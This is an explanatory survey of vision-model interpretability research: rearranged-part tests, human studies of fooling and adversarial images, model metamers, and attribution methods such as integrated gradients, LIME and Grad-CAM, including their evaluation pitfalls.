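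### Blocking attention between distant patches

Doshi and colleagues blocked attention in DINOv2 and found that its score depended on information from patches more than two steps away. When they restricted one layer at a time, the middle layers mattered most. The supervised ViT-B/16, which had a low score to begin with, depended less on distant patches.

"Distant" is relative here. DINOv2-B/14 divides a 224-pixel image into patches 14 pixels wide, so two steps are 28 pixels, less than half the width of one of the 16 squares that make up an animal. The experiment therefore shows that DINOv2 needs information from beyond a patch's immediate surroundings, but not how far away that information must be. The model could be comparing a head with a tail, or an eye with a nearby ear.

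Convolutional networks have no attention to block, so the researchers compared the networks' internal values for different images. In the early layers of EVA-CLIP, a large transformer trained with captions, two images made of the same pieces had similar values even if they showed different animals. By the last layers, sharing pieces no longer made a difference, and images of the same animal were the most similar. In ResNet-50, images with the same pieces remained the most similar through the last layer, which is consistent with its low score.

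### When networks learn to use arrangement

Doshi and colleagues think that the training objective matters most. In DINOv2's training, one copy of the network receives a small crop of an image and has to match the output of another copy that is given a larger crop, so it must learn how a part relates to the whole. Training with captions may have a similar effect because they describe the whole image. Training a network to fill in missing pixels was not enough by itself.

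The results in *When Models See Wholes* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2026) suggest that architecture matters too. The standard ViT-B/16, which learns a separate code for each position in the image, scored 23.6%. Versions with rotary position embedding, which makes the interaction between two patches depend on their relative positions, scored 51.4%, although they were also trained with labels. The paper still describes supervised convolutional networks and transformers as failing where transformers trained without labels or with captions succeed, but the rotary versions are a partial exception. Because the 86 models included no convolutional network trained with captions or by DINOv2's method, the comparison can't show whether such a network would do well.

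Convolutional networks can learn to use the arrangement of parts when it helps with the task. In *Configural processing as an optimized strategy for robust object recognition*, Jang, Sinha and Boix (2025) trained networks to identify figures made of letters, using either the arrangement of the parts or the parts themselves as the clue. The networks that learned the arrangement recognised the figures better when they were rotated, resized or made from new parts. When both clues were available, the arrangement had more influence than the parts.

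Baker and colleagues found the opposite with circles and squares, where the network relied on the pieces rather than their arrangement. The difference in tasks may explain this. A corner is enough to identify a square in ordinary outlines, and AlexNet started that task with features learned from ImageNet, where local evidence works well. Baker and colleagues suspected that a convolutional network would not learn spatial relations when local contours are enough to separate the categories. Jang and colleagues' results suggest that this is too pessimistic, at least for composite letters.

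Faces are a more natural example. Nearly every face has two eyes, a nose and a mouth, so the distances between them help to tell people apart. *Deep convolutional neural networks are sensitive to face configuration* (2024) reports that two convolutional networks trained on faces, an Inception and a ResNet, detected changes in a face's layout as well as in its features. Networks from the same families trained to classify objects show limited sensitivity to overall shape, so the difference probably comes from the training.

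Even AlexNet encodes some information about layout. Tang, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *The contribution of object identity and configuration to scene representation*, changed either the objects in a scene or their positions and measured how four convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, responded. In all four, early layers were more sensitive to changes in position and later layers to changes in the objects. Early layers keep a detailed grid of the image, so almost any movement changes their values. Later layers, which are closer to the predicted label, evidently discard some of the information about position.

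The evidence favours the local-pattern view for the networks of 2014, though arrangement over short distances seems to matter somewhat. This conclusion does not apply to newer transformers such as SigLIP and DINOv2, whose classifications often change when the same pieces are rearranged to form a different animal.

In the earlier illustration of the striped school bus, the bands repeat every 64 pixels in a 256-pixel image, so a rearrangement test that cut it into a 4 × 4 grid would produce 16 identical squares, and shuffling them would change nothing. A better test would cut the image into four vertical strips and shift every second strip down by 32 pixels, moving whatever falls off the bottom to the top. Yellow would then lie beside black at each cut, which would break the long bands but keep the horizontal edges within each strip. AlexNet's bus logit should fall sharply if it depends on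 long bands that resemble the side of a bus, but hardly change if it depends on yellow-black edges wherever they occur. The cuts would also add vertical edges, so the researcher should draw thin vertical lines at the same places on the original image and check that these alone do not lower the logit.

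## Whether people see what the network sees

People who hear that AlexNet labelled the striped image "school bus" often say they can see why. The colours are right, and the black bands could be a bus's rails or windows. This doesn't show that the network responded to the same resemblance, because these people knew the label before they looked for a reason, and the same bands might have made "bee" or "taxi" seem just as sensible. A fairer test is to show fooling images to people without telling them the network's label and see whether they can guess the label.

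### Guessing the network's label

Nguyen and colleagues called their fooling images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes" without testing this on people. Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested it in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They told online participants about a machine that names pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers, then asked them to guess its answers.

In the first experiment, participants saw 48 CPPN images that had fooled AlexNet. Each image came with AlexNet's label and a label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. Participants picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time. The rate was above chance for 98% of participants and for 45 of the 48 images.

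A random alternative can be easy to rule out. For example, people prefer "bagel" to "pinwheel" for a golden blob because bagels are golden. In the second experiment, participants therefore chose between AlexNet's top two labels, which for the blob were "bagel" and "pretzel". They still favoured the top label, though less strongly.

In the third experiment, participants saw all 48 labels at once. AlexNet's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% for guessing. A separate group saw the same images and labels but was asked only "What is this?" The results were nearly the same, so the agreement did not depend on people trying to reason like a machine.

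Zhou and Firestone also tested eight of the static-like images made with direct encoding. Participants saw a label and five photographs of the object, then picked the image that fitted best. They did better than chance and improved with practice. Zhou and Firestone point out that a close look at these images often reveals a small object-like shape near the centre.

### Two ways of counting the same answers

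When participants chose from 48 labels, 88% of them agreed with AlexNet more often than chance. But Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that the 335 people in the two 48-label experiments matched the network on about 10% of the images on average, and none matched it on even half.

The table covers all eight experiments. Zhou and Firestone reported the shares of people and images above chance, and Dujmović and colleagues calculated the average agreement.

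| Task | People above chance | Images above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random one | 98% | 94% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Network's first or second choice | 91% | 71% | 61.6% | 50% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 88% | 79% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 90% | 81% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Eight static-like images | 81% | 100% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
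| Altered handwritten digits | 89% | 73% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise in one corner | 87% | 100% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with a misleading surface | 83% | 78% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most when there are many labels. Someone who guesses among 48 labels for 48 images will match the network once on average. The original method counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how blindfolded participants would do. If K is the number of matches, the share who would count as agreeing with the network is

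$$P(K \ge 2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(K = 1) \approx 26.4\% + 18.6\% = 45\%$$

Even a slight ability to match the network greatly raises the share of participants who score above chance. If every participant had a 10% chance of matching the network on each image, the same method would put about 98% of them above chance, even though they would disagree with the network nine times out of ten. The actual shares, 88% and 90%, are somewhat lower, presumably because some participants did worse than others.

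A stricter count also lowers the figures for the first experiment. *An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019* (2019), a blog post, counts people as above chance only if their scores would be unlikely to come from guessing. With two options and 48 images, a person needs about 32 matches instead of 25. The share of people above chance falls from 98% to 81.2%, and the share of images from 94% to 85.4%.

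Firestone reviewed the critique by Dujmović and colleagues, and the journal eLife published the reviews alongside it. The review defends the original method by comparing it to a test of a diet. One can ask how much weight the dieters lost on average or how many of them lost any, and the second question is a reasonable way to check a claim that the diet is totally ineffective. The review also quotes Nguyen as accepting that "totally unrecognizable" might have been an overstatement.

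Dujmović and colleagues agree that the original method is suitable for testing whether people do better than chance. Neither side disputes that people do, or that people and the network disagree on most images when there are 48 labels to choose from. They differ over why people do better than chance. Zhou and Firestone infer that people and networks give weight to some of the same features, or at least can do so. Dujmović and colleagues think participants made educated guesses from superficial features such as colour and curvature.

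### Labels that fit equally well

A breakdown by image supports the idea that people were making educated guesses. Their agreement with the network came largely from a minority of the images. One plainly looks like a chain-link fence, which is what the network called it. Another has the repeating rectangles of a computer keyboard, though other objects have those too. Dujmović and colleagues put agreement at or below chance for 21 of the 48 images, evidently by a stricter standard than the original count. On average, the network's label was only the ninth or tenth most popular choice.

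They then tested ten of these images with alternative labels that shared a visible feature with the image. For an image containing a fluorescent orange curve, which the network had labelled "volcano", participants chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across the ten images, they picked the network's label 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A second group, which saw random alternatives, picked it 49.8% of the time. The network's confidence was above 99% even though it could have chosen any of the look-alike labels.

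The researchers chose the look-alike labels by eye, so the low score partly reflects how well they chose. The score also doesn't prove that the network used a different feature than people did. The network may have responded to the same orange curve but linked it more strongly to volcanoes than to lamps. The experiment does show that the visible feature left people with several possible labels, and that random alternatives had made their agreement with the network look more specific than it was.

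In another experiment, Dujmović and colleagues took five of the images that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved for the same label and asked 100 people which looked most like the labelled object and which looked least like it. New participants then chose among four labels, one of them the network's. They chose the network's label much more often than chance for the most similar images and much less often than chance for the least similar ones. The network's confidence was the same for both sets.

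How much an image looks like an object to people is therefore a poor guide to how confidently the network will label it as that object. For the same reason, a single well-known image can mislead. The striped bus may have become a popular example partly because its label is easy to defend, and another image given the same label with the same confidence might not have resembled anything to people.

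How well people do on static-like images depends on how the images are made. Dujmović and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 gave a chosen label more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images and picked the one that matched the label. They did no better than chance, and no single image scored significantly above chance. Small shapes near the centres of the evolved images may have made those easier to match.

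The reviewers objected that if two copies of AlexNet trained on different photographs also disagreed about such images, then chance performance by people would not show a difference between people and networks in general. The final experiment partly addresses this by using 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks had labelled identically. When the alternatives were look-alikes, participants chose the networks' label slightly less often than they would have by guessing. They also agreed with one another more than with the networks.

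This test made it hard for people to agree with the networks' labels, because the researchers removed images that plainly showed the labelled object and based the alternatives on names that other people had suggested for the images. With random alternatives, agreement was again above chance. Still, a pattern that nearly all of these networks detected did not lead people to the same label.

### Looking like a bus and looking to be a bus

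Zhou and Firestone doubt that their participants truly recognised most of the images. They argue that people distinguish looking like something from looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for a dog, and a snakeskin shoe shares features with a snake. The striped image can look like a school bus in the same way. A standard network cannot express this distinction because it has to choose a label.

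This explains well why the label seems odd, and it may also explain some of the network's confidence. Zhou and Firestone suggest treating participants' choices as votes and passing them through a softmax, which could turn a modest lead into near certainty. But when participants chose among 48 labels, their most popular choice differed from the network's for at least three-quarters of the images, so the softmax would often give high confidence to a different label.

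The argument also does not show which pattern the network used. A person who says the stripes look like a bus could mean the colours, the lines or the long body. The network might respond to only one of these, or to something the person has not noticed.

A label that makes sense to people is only weak evidence that the network used the pattern they see. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people would find the label sensible 90% of the time if the network used that pattern, and 60% of the time if it used something else. The second figure is high because an evolved image often has the right colours for its label, and a person who knows the label can usually find some resemblance. A sensible label then multiplies the odds that the network used the pattern by 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5, which raises a starting probability of 50% to only 60%.

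### Faint changes that sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) found in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that perturbations made to fool networks can also affect people to some extent, which one might not expect if the networks' labels depended on faint pixel values. They made perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, with the networks' input blurred to imitate the human eye. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 of 255 brightness levels, enough for people to notice. Each of 38 participants saw an image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between two labels such as "cat" and "dog".

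Participants made more mistakes on these images than on the originals. They also generally made more mistakes on them than on images to which the researchers had added the same perturbation upside down, so the loss of image quality was not the only cause. In another condition, participants had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they had to answer "cat" or "dog" for an image of an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". They chose the targeted label more often than chance. With unlimited time, people generally saw the original object.

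In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. Participants saw two versions of the same photograph, each perturbed towards a different label, and had to say, for instance, which version of an omelette looked more like a cat. Even when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels, their choices tended to match the networks' predictions.

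The effect was real but very small. At that perturbation size, people chose the targeted version 52% of the time, while a network that wasn't used to make the perturbations chose it 85.3% of the time. People's sensitivity to such faint signals is therefore far too weak to explain the 74% agreement on fooling images.

The signals that people did pick up may have been faint contours. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations made with a convolutional network and with a transformer, and participants found the transformer's more convincing. The transformer's perturbations contained more edges, and participants' preferences correlated weakly with the difference in edge strength. This suggests that even perturbations of this kind can contain some local shape.

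Zhou and Firestone similarly argue that perturbations too small for people to see may fail to fool them because the eye has limited resolution, rather than because people recognise objects differently from networks. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also make mistakes after changes that are easy to see, such as a new colour or pose, so eyesight cannot be the main explanation.

A pattern that people cannot see may still be a real regularity in photographs, like the differences in plumage colour that some birds can see and most people cannot. It may also be an artefact, a repeatable pattern that arises from the way an instrument processes its input. Artefacts can mislead, but they can also be useful once someone understands their origin. The Doppler effect makes a passing train's horn seem to change pitch, and weather forecasters use the same effect to measure speed. Some non-robust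 features might be artefacts that predict the label because of how networks process photographs. One way to check would be to train networks of very different designs on the same photographs, since a feature that appears in all of them is less likely to come from the way any one of them processes its input.

### Images that a network treats as the same

The experiments so far began with a network's label and asked whether people would choose it. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, began with a photograph that people recognise and looked for other images that a network could not tell apart from it. They started with random noise and adjusted the pixels until the network's internal values at a chosen layer nearly matched those for the photograph:

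$$\min_{x'} \frac{\lVert F(x') - F(x) \rVert}{\lVert F(x) \rVert}$$

Here x is the photograph, x′ is the new image and F gives the values at that layer. Later layers receive only these values, so they respond almost identically to both images and the network gives both the same label. The researchers call the new image a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart.

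People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. They easily recognised those made from early layers, which looked much like the original photographs. For the last layers, their accuracy fell almost to chance, and many of the images looked like noise. This happened with all ten standard vision networks tested. A network can therefore respond to an image that looks like noise to people as it does to a photograph of a bus, and label both "bus".

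Training on restyled photographs, which raises shape bias, did not make the metamers easier for people to recognise. Adversarial training helped considerably, though metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Other networks often failed to recognise a network's metamers too, and the metamers they did recognise tended to be those that people could recognise. Much of the mismatch therefore seems to come from peculiarities of individual networks. The striped image is different, since CPPN images often transferred between networks.

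As with fooling images, the search method affects how the metamers look. When Feather and colleagues added a preference for smooth images, people recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than the photographs. The test can rule out a close match between a network and human vision but cannot establish one, because even a system that copied its input would pass. Its only metamer would be the original photograph.

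### What stronger evidence from people would look like

A better test would compare the network with people on images where different explanations predict different answers, and measure how well people agree with one another. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) come close to this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 images on which two of four adversarially trained networks disagreed. For example, one network might favour "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

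The four networks matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time, while the majority of the other participants matched them at least 85% of the time. The networks' rates had to average about 50%, because anyone who agreed with one network disagreed with the other. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people much better than the rest, but it did not.

The results for 17 other adversarially trained networks are more informative because the researchers had not built the images around them. These networks had evidently learned something that people also use, since they agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, but people agreed with each other more often, 81.3% of the time. All of these networks were newer and more robust than AlexNet, so the figures do not apply to it directly.

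Mistakes can reveal more than correct answers. *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* describes a measure called error consistency, which checks whether two observers go wrong on the same images. It is usually calculated as

$$\kappa = \frac{o - e}{1 - e}$$

where o is the share of images that both get right or both get wrong, and e is the share expected from their accuracies alone. If a person and a network are each right 80% of the time, e is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An observed share of 0.84 would give a κ of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect consistency. Earlier studies using this approach found striking differences between the errors of people and networks.

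The striped image has no correct label, so error consistency does not apply to it. Researchers could make a few dozen versions of it, for example with upright bands, grey bands, wider bands or a single edge. People who had never heard the network's answer would rate how well "school bus", "taxi", "bee" and several other labels fit each version, and the researchers would compare the "school bus" ratings with AlexNet's bus logit. If turning the bands upright sharply lowered the ratings but left the logit unchanged, people and the network would be responding to different patterns. If the ratings and the logit rose and fell together across all the versions, it would be much more likely than it is now that people and the network respond to the same pattern.

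## Methods for finding what drives one prediction

Comparing people's ratings with the bus logit uses only AlexNet's outputs. Researchers who have the weights can also trace a single prediction back to the pixels. Most methods for doing this produce an attribution map, which shows how responsible each pixel is for a label. The methods define responsibility differently, so they can produce different maps for the same image.

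### Input gradients

A gradient measures how much a logit changes when one pixel value changes slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated a network near a given image by a linear function:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^\top I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

Here S_c is the logit of label c, I_0 is the image being examined, and w contains a slope for each colour value. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue slope, and the map displays the largest of their absolute values. Computing the map takes a single backward pass through the network.

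The pixels to which a prediction is most sensitive often lie on the object. Simonyan and colleagues combined these pixels with a step that groups pixels of similar colour, which let them draw boxes around objects using a network trained only on image labels. Their error in a 2013 localisation contest was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner.

A feature can contribute a great deal to a logit even when its gradient is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is responsible for the whole output. Similarly, if the yellow in an image has already raised a bus feature to its maximum, a gradient map could show the yellow pixels as unimportant.

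Gradient maps can also produce the opposite error by highlighting pixels that could be altered to change the label, even if their present values contribute little to it. The fast gradient sign method uses similar gradients to make such alterations, called adversarial perturbations.

### Integrated gradients

To get around flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues add up the slopes along a path. The path starts at a baseline image, usually plain black, and gradually turns into the real image:

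$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

F is the network's output for the label, x is the image, x′ is the baseline, and α runs from 0 to 1 along the path. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average slope is 0.5, and 2 × 0.5 = 1, so x now gets credit for the whole output. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. Using 20 to 300 steps along the path usually gives a good approximation.

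The baseline strongly affects the result. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) explains that a pixel value equal to the baseline always gets zero attribution, because x_i − x′_i is zero. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no attribution. The black bands on the striped school bus would get almost none, however much the label depended on them. A white baseline could shift much of the attribution to the black bands, since black differs from white in all three colour values, while yellow differs mainly in blue.

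A blurred copy of the image can also serve as a baseline. A heavy blur would turn the stripes a nearly uniform dark yellow. Both sets of bands could then get credit for differing from the baseline, but their average colour could not. Averaging over many random-noise baselines avoids a fixed blind spot, but someone still has to choose what kind of noise represents missing information.

Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that integrated gradients do not address interactions between input features. Suppose a network's output is window × wheel, with both features equal to 1 and a baseline of 0. Integrated gradients give each feature 0.5. They give the same values if the output is (window + wheel) / 2, even though the first network needs both parts and the second adds them up. Removing the wheel would distinguish the networks, because the output would fall to 0 in the first and 0.5 in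 the second.

### Covering parts of the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square over photographs and recorded the network's confidence in the correct label at each position. The same procedure works with the logit:

$$\Delta(p) = S_c(x) - S_c(x_{\text{covered at } p})$$

A large Δ means that covering position p removed a lot of support for the label. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, confidence in "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the dog's ball was still visible. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the car, but the label depended most on a wheel. So the most active feature in a layer may not be the one that matters most for the label.

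Covering part of an image tests the effect of an actual change, unlike a gradient, but it can miss evidence that occurs in several places. In the earlier toy network with 49 striped patches, each with a bus logit of 15, covering any one patch lowers the average logit to about 14.7 and confidence from 99.97% to 99.96%. The resulting map would be almost uniform, so a reader could wrongly conclude that the stripes did not matter.

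LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, covers several regions at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, including one whose weights are secret. For images, it works as follows:

1. Divide the image into regions of similar neighbouring pixels, known as superpixels.
2. Make many copies of the image, each with a random set of regions greyed out.
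3. Record the network's confidence in the label for each copy.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts this confidence from which regions are visible, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.

The last step chooses the region weights w that minimise

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w \cdot z'\big)^2$$

where z is an altered copy, f(z) is the network's confidence, z′ lists each region as 1 (visible) or 0 (grey), and π is the weight for closeness. LIME also limits how many regions can have a non-zero weight, so that people can read the result. According to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), the default settings use 50 regions and 1,000 copies, a tiny fraction of the 2⁵⁰ possible combinations.

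Ribeiro and colleagues warn that every linear model may be inaccurate if the network behaves very non-linearly near the image. The regions can also mislead. *LIMEcraft* (2021) points out that the algorithm draws them without understanding the scene, and that noise can change their boundaries. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) compares ways of drawing regions on scanned documents, where the regions drawn determine which explanations are possible.

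On the striped image, the regions would probably follow the bands. LIME could then estimate how much each band mattered, but it would have trouble isolating the effect of an edge, which lies between two regions and changes when either turns grey.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses features from late in the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give its formula, which comes from earlier work by Selvaraju and colleagues:

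$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L_{ij} = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

A^k is the grid of outputs from feature k in the last convolutional layer, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. The method first averages the slopes for each feature to estimate how strongly it supports label c. It then adds up the features at each position, using these averages as weights. If an edge feature at one position has an output of 3 and a weight of 0.5, and a sky feature there has an output of 2 and a weight of −0.4, the map's value is 1.5 − 0.8 = 0.7. Where only the sky feature is active, the sum is negative and the map shows 0.

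A separate map for each label lets a researcher compare "school bus" with "minibus", for example. But the maps are coarse. If the last grid has 7 × 7 positions, each spans 32 pixels of a 224-pixel image, about the height of one band in the earlier illustration. Enlarging the grid to the size of the image makes the map smoother but adds no detail. A late unit's receptive field can also be as wide as the whole image, so something far from a highlighted position may be responsible for its value.

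### Does the map depend on the network?

A map can look convincing because it traces the objects in the image, even if it reflects little of what the network has learned. To test this, Adebayo and colleagues gradually erased what an Inception v3 network had learned. They replaced its weights with random ones in 17 stages, starting at the last layer and working back, and recomputed the maps at each stage.

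"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether explanation maps depend on what a network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random ones. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, as they should. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients each time it passes back through a ReLU, hardly changed. Multiplying them by Grad-CAM maps did not fix this.

With integrated gradients, the pattern of positive and negative attributions no longer matched the original once the last layers had random weights. But when the researchers ignored the signs, as in many published maps, the outline of a bird remained visible through several more stages of randomisation. The method multiplies the slopes by the input's difference from the baseline, so its maps keep some of the input's structure. With a black baseline, a map of the striped image would probably show stripes even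 if AlexNet's weights were random.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the training set. On handwritten digits, guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit, although the digit's shape was now unrelated to its label. Some methods produced maps much like the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

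How well a method does on these checks depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. Ordinary gradients and guided backpropagation now both highlighted the relevant object, and their maps differed visibly from those of a random network. When an image contains only one object, there may be little else for a map to highlight. The striped image is even less favourable because it has the same strong edges everywhere.

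### What recent evaluations favour

Researchers usually compare attribution methods by removing pixels from the image, starting with those that have the highest attributions. In this deletion test, a better attribution map makes the logit fall faster. The insertion test adds the pixels to a blank image in the same order, so a better map makes the logit rise faster. But the researcher has to choose what replaces a removed pixel.

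Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, examined how much this choice matters by comparing more than 15 attribution methods for a ResNet-50 on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, with fill-ins such as black, average colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The deletion rankings changed greatly from one fill-in to another, and were similarly unstable for a vision transformer.

Even in a linear model, which input appears more important depends on how the inputs are changed. Suppose the score is a + 2b, with a = 3 and b = 1. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 3 and setting b to zero lowers it by 2, so a appears more important. But adding the same amount of noise to each changes the score twice as much through b, which makes b appear more important. Picard and colleagues proved that for linear models, a fill-in of zero favours integrated gradients and covering, while added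 noise favours plain gradients.

The insertion rankings were more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the image was still mostly fill-in and unlike the training data. A method could therefore score well by quickly making the image look ordinary again, whether or not it had found the pixels that mattered.

Other recent work agrees that the choice of test affects which method wins:

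- *Learn to Rank* (2026) presents a method that learns to order the pixels. On two vision transformers, it matched or beat the strongest existing methods, particularly on deletion. The scores average over black, mean-colour and blurred fill-ins, which reduces the dependence on any one of them. But the comparison comes from the method's own developers and does not cover convolutional networks.
- *NObSP* (2026) concludes that no single measure is neutral across families of methods. It tests class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, by removing whole regions, because removing single pixels does not suit such coarse maps.
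- *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that some evaluations check whether the attributions add up to the change in output. Integrated gradients pass automatically, because they have this property by design.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Sufficiency measures how much of the output remains when only the highlighted part of the input is kept, while comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls when that part is removed. A map that highlights a single band of the stripes scores well on sufficiency if that band alone is enough for the bus label, but badly on comprehensiveness if the other bands are also enough.

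Retraining the network on the altered images avoids errors caused by their unfamiliarity. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that when Hooker and colleagues did this, several attribution methods did little better than a random ranking of the pixels. But a retrained network may rely on different features from the original. Even without retraining, a network can reach the same answer for an altered image in a different way. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) therefore compares a network's internal values for the altered image with those for the original.

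These evaluations do not support choosing one method for every purpose. For the striped image, Grad-CAM and plain gradients have the advantage that they passed the original randomisation tests, and covering part of the image directly measures its effect on the prediction. A finding that holds across these methods and several fill-ins deserves more trust than a map from the top-ranked method on one benchmark.

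### Images optimised to excite a unit

Another approach is to create an image that strongly activates a chosen unit or label. Simonyan and colleagues started from a blank image and followed the gradient to maximise

$$S_c(I) - \lambda \lVert I \rVert_2^2$$

where λ sets the penalty for large pixel values. They maximised the logit because a search can also raise confidence by lowering the other labels' logits. When they maximised confidence instead, the images were less clear. The search that produced the striped bus used confidence, so some details of the stripes may be there to suppress competing labels. Evolving a new image for the bus logit alone would help to separate the two effects.

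An optimised image shows one pattern that is enough to activate a unit, but the unit may respond to something else in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built an extreme example by adding a small circuit to InceptionV1. One part of the circuit distinguishes photographs from images under optimisation, which is easy because optimisation starts from noise. The circuit then passes on the output of a feather-detecting unit for photographs and a doughnut-detecting unit for optimised images.

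Optimising an image to activate the circuit's final unit produces doughnuts, although the unit responds to feathers in photographs. Manipulating every unit in the last layer this way lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A slightly different circuit made the optimised images show the Mona Lisa.

For each label, they then compared an unaltered InceptionV1's internal values for optimised images with its values for photographs. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs with the same label and 0 is the similarity between photographs with different labels. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, the optimised images scored close to 0, so an optimised "cat" was about as similar to cat photographs as a photograph of an aeroplane was. Similarity rose only in the last third.

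Geirhos and colleagues proved that, without strong assumptions about a unit, its highest- and lowest-scoring images are not enough to reliably predict whether its response to a new image will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. For example, two units might both respond most to the same stripes and least to the same black image, while one responds strongly to photographs of buses and the other not at all. They recommend using optimised images to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them.

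The same check would be useful for the striped bus, which is also an optimised image. A researcher could compare AlexNet's internal values for the stripes with its values for bus photographs, layer by layer, using photographs of other objects as a reference. If the values for the stripes and the buses were similar only in the last layers, the network would probably be computing the label differently than it does for real buses.

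### Pixels that are enough for a label

The sparse subsets in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* come from a search for the fewest pixels that keep a network confident. The original procedure masks each remaining pixel in turn, removes the one whose loss reduces confidence least, and repeats. It then keeps the smallest set of last survivors that reaches a chosen confidence:

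$$f_c(x_S) \ge \tau$$

S is the set of visible pixels, x_S is the image with the rest set to the average colour, f_c is the confidence in label c, and τ is the threshold. For ImageNet, the researchers used gradients to remove many pixels at a time, because testing them one by one would take too long.

On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of an image's 1,024 pixels, or about 50, were enough on average for 99% confidence. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 network needed 9.14% of the pixels on average to reach 90% confidence. Many of these pixels lay outside the object. In an image of a pizza, they followed the plate and the table, and in an image of a traffic light, they were in the sky.

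The researchers also trained new networks on images reduced to 5% of their pixels. The table compares the accuracy of ResNet-18 and people on CIFAR-10, where guessing would be right 10% of the time.

| Who classified the images | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full | Full | 95.2% |
| ResNet-18 | Full | Selected 5% of pixels | 94.8% |
| ResNet-18 | Selected 5% | Selected 5% | 95.0% |
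| ResNet-18 | Random 5% | Random 5% | 51.3% |
| People | None | Selected 5% | 19.2% |
| People | None | Full | About 94% |

Only four people judged the reduced images, but the gap is too large to be explained by the small number of judges. On ImageNet, an Inception v3 trained and tested on 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for the network trained on full images.

The researchers conclude that the subsets contain real statistical patterns that predict the labels. However, the procedure keeps the pixels that best support the first network's answer, so the positions of those pixels could reveal that answer to the second network. Training a network on the positions alone, with every kept pixel set to white, would show how much of the accuracy comes from the positions.

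The subsets were also specific to the network that selected them. One ResNet-18 classified 94.8% of its own subsets correctly, but another ResNet-18 trained from different starting weights classified only 25.8% of them correctly. On average, networks were slightly more confident on the subsets than on the full photographs, so the procedure may find pixels that produce the prediction partly because the rest of the image is blank.

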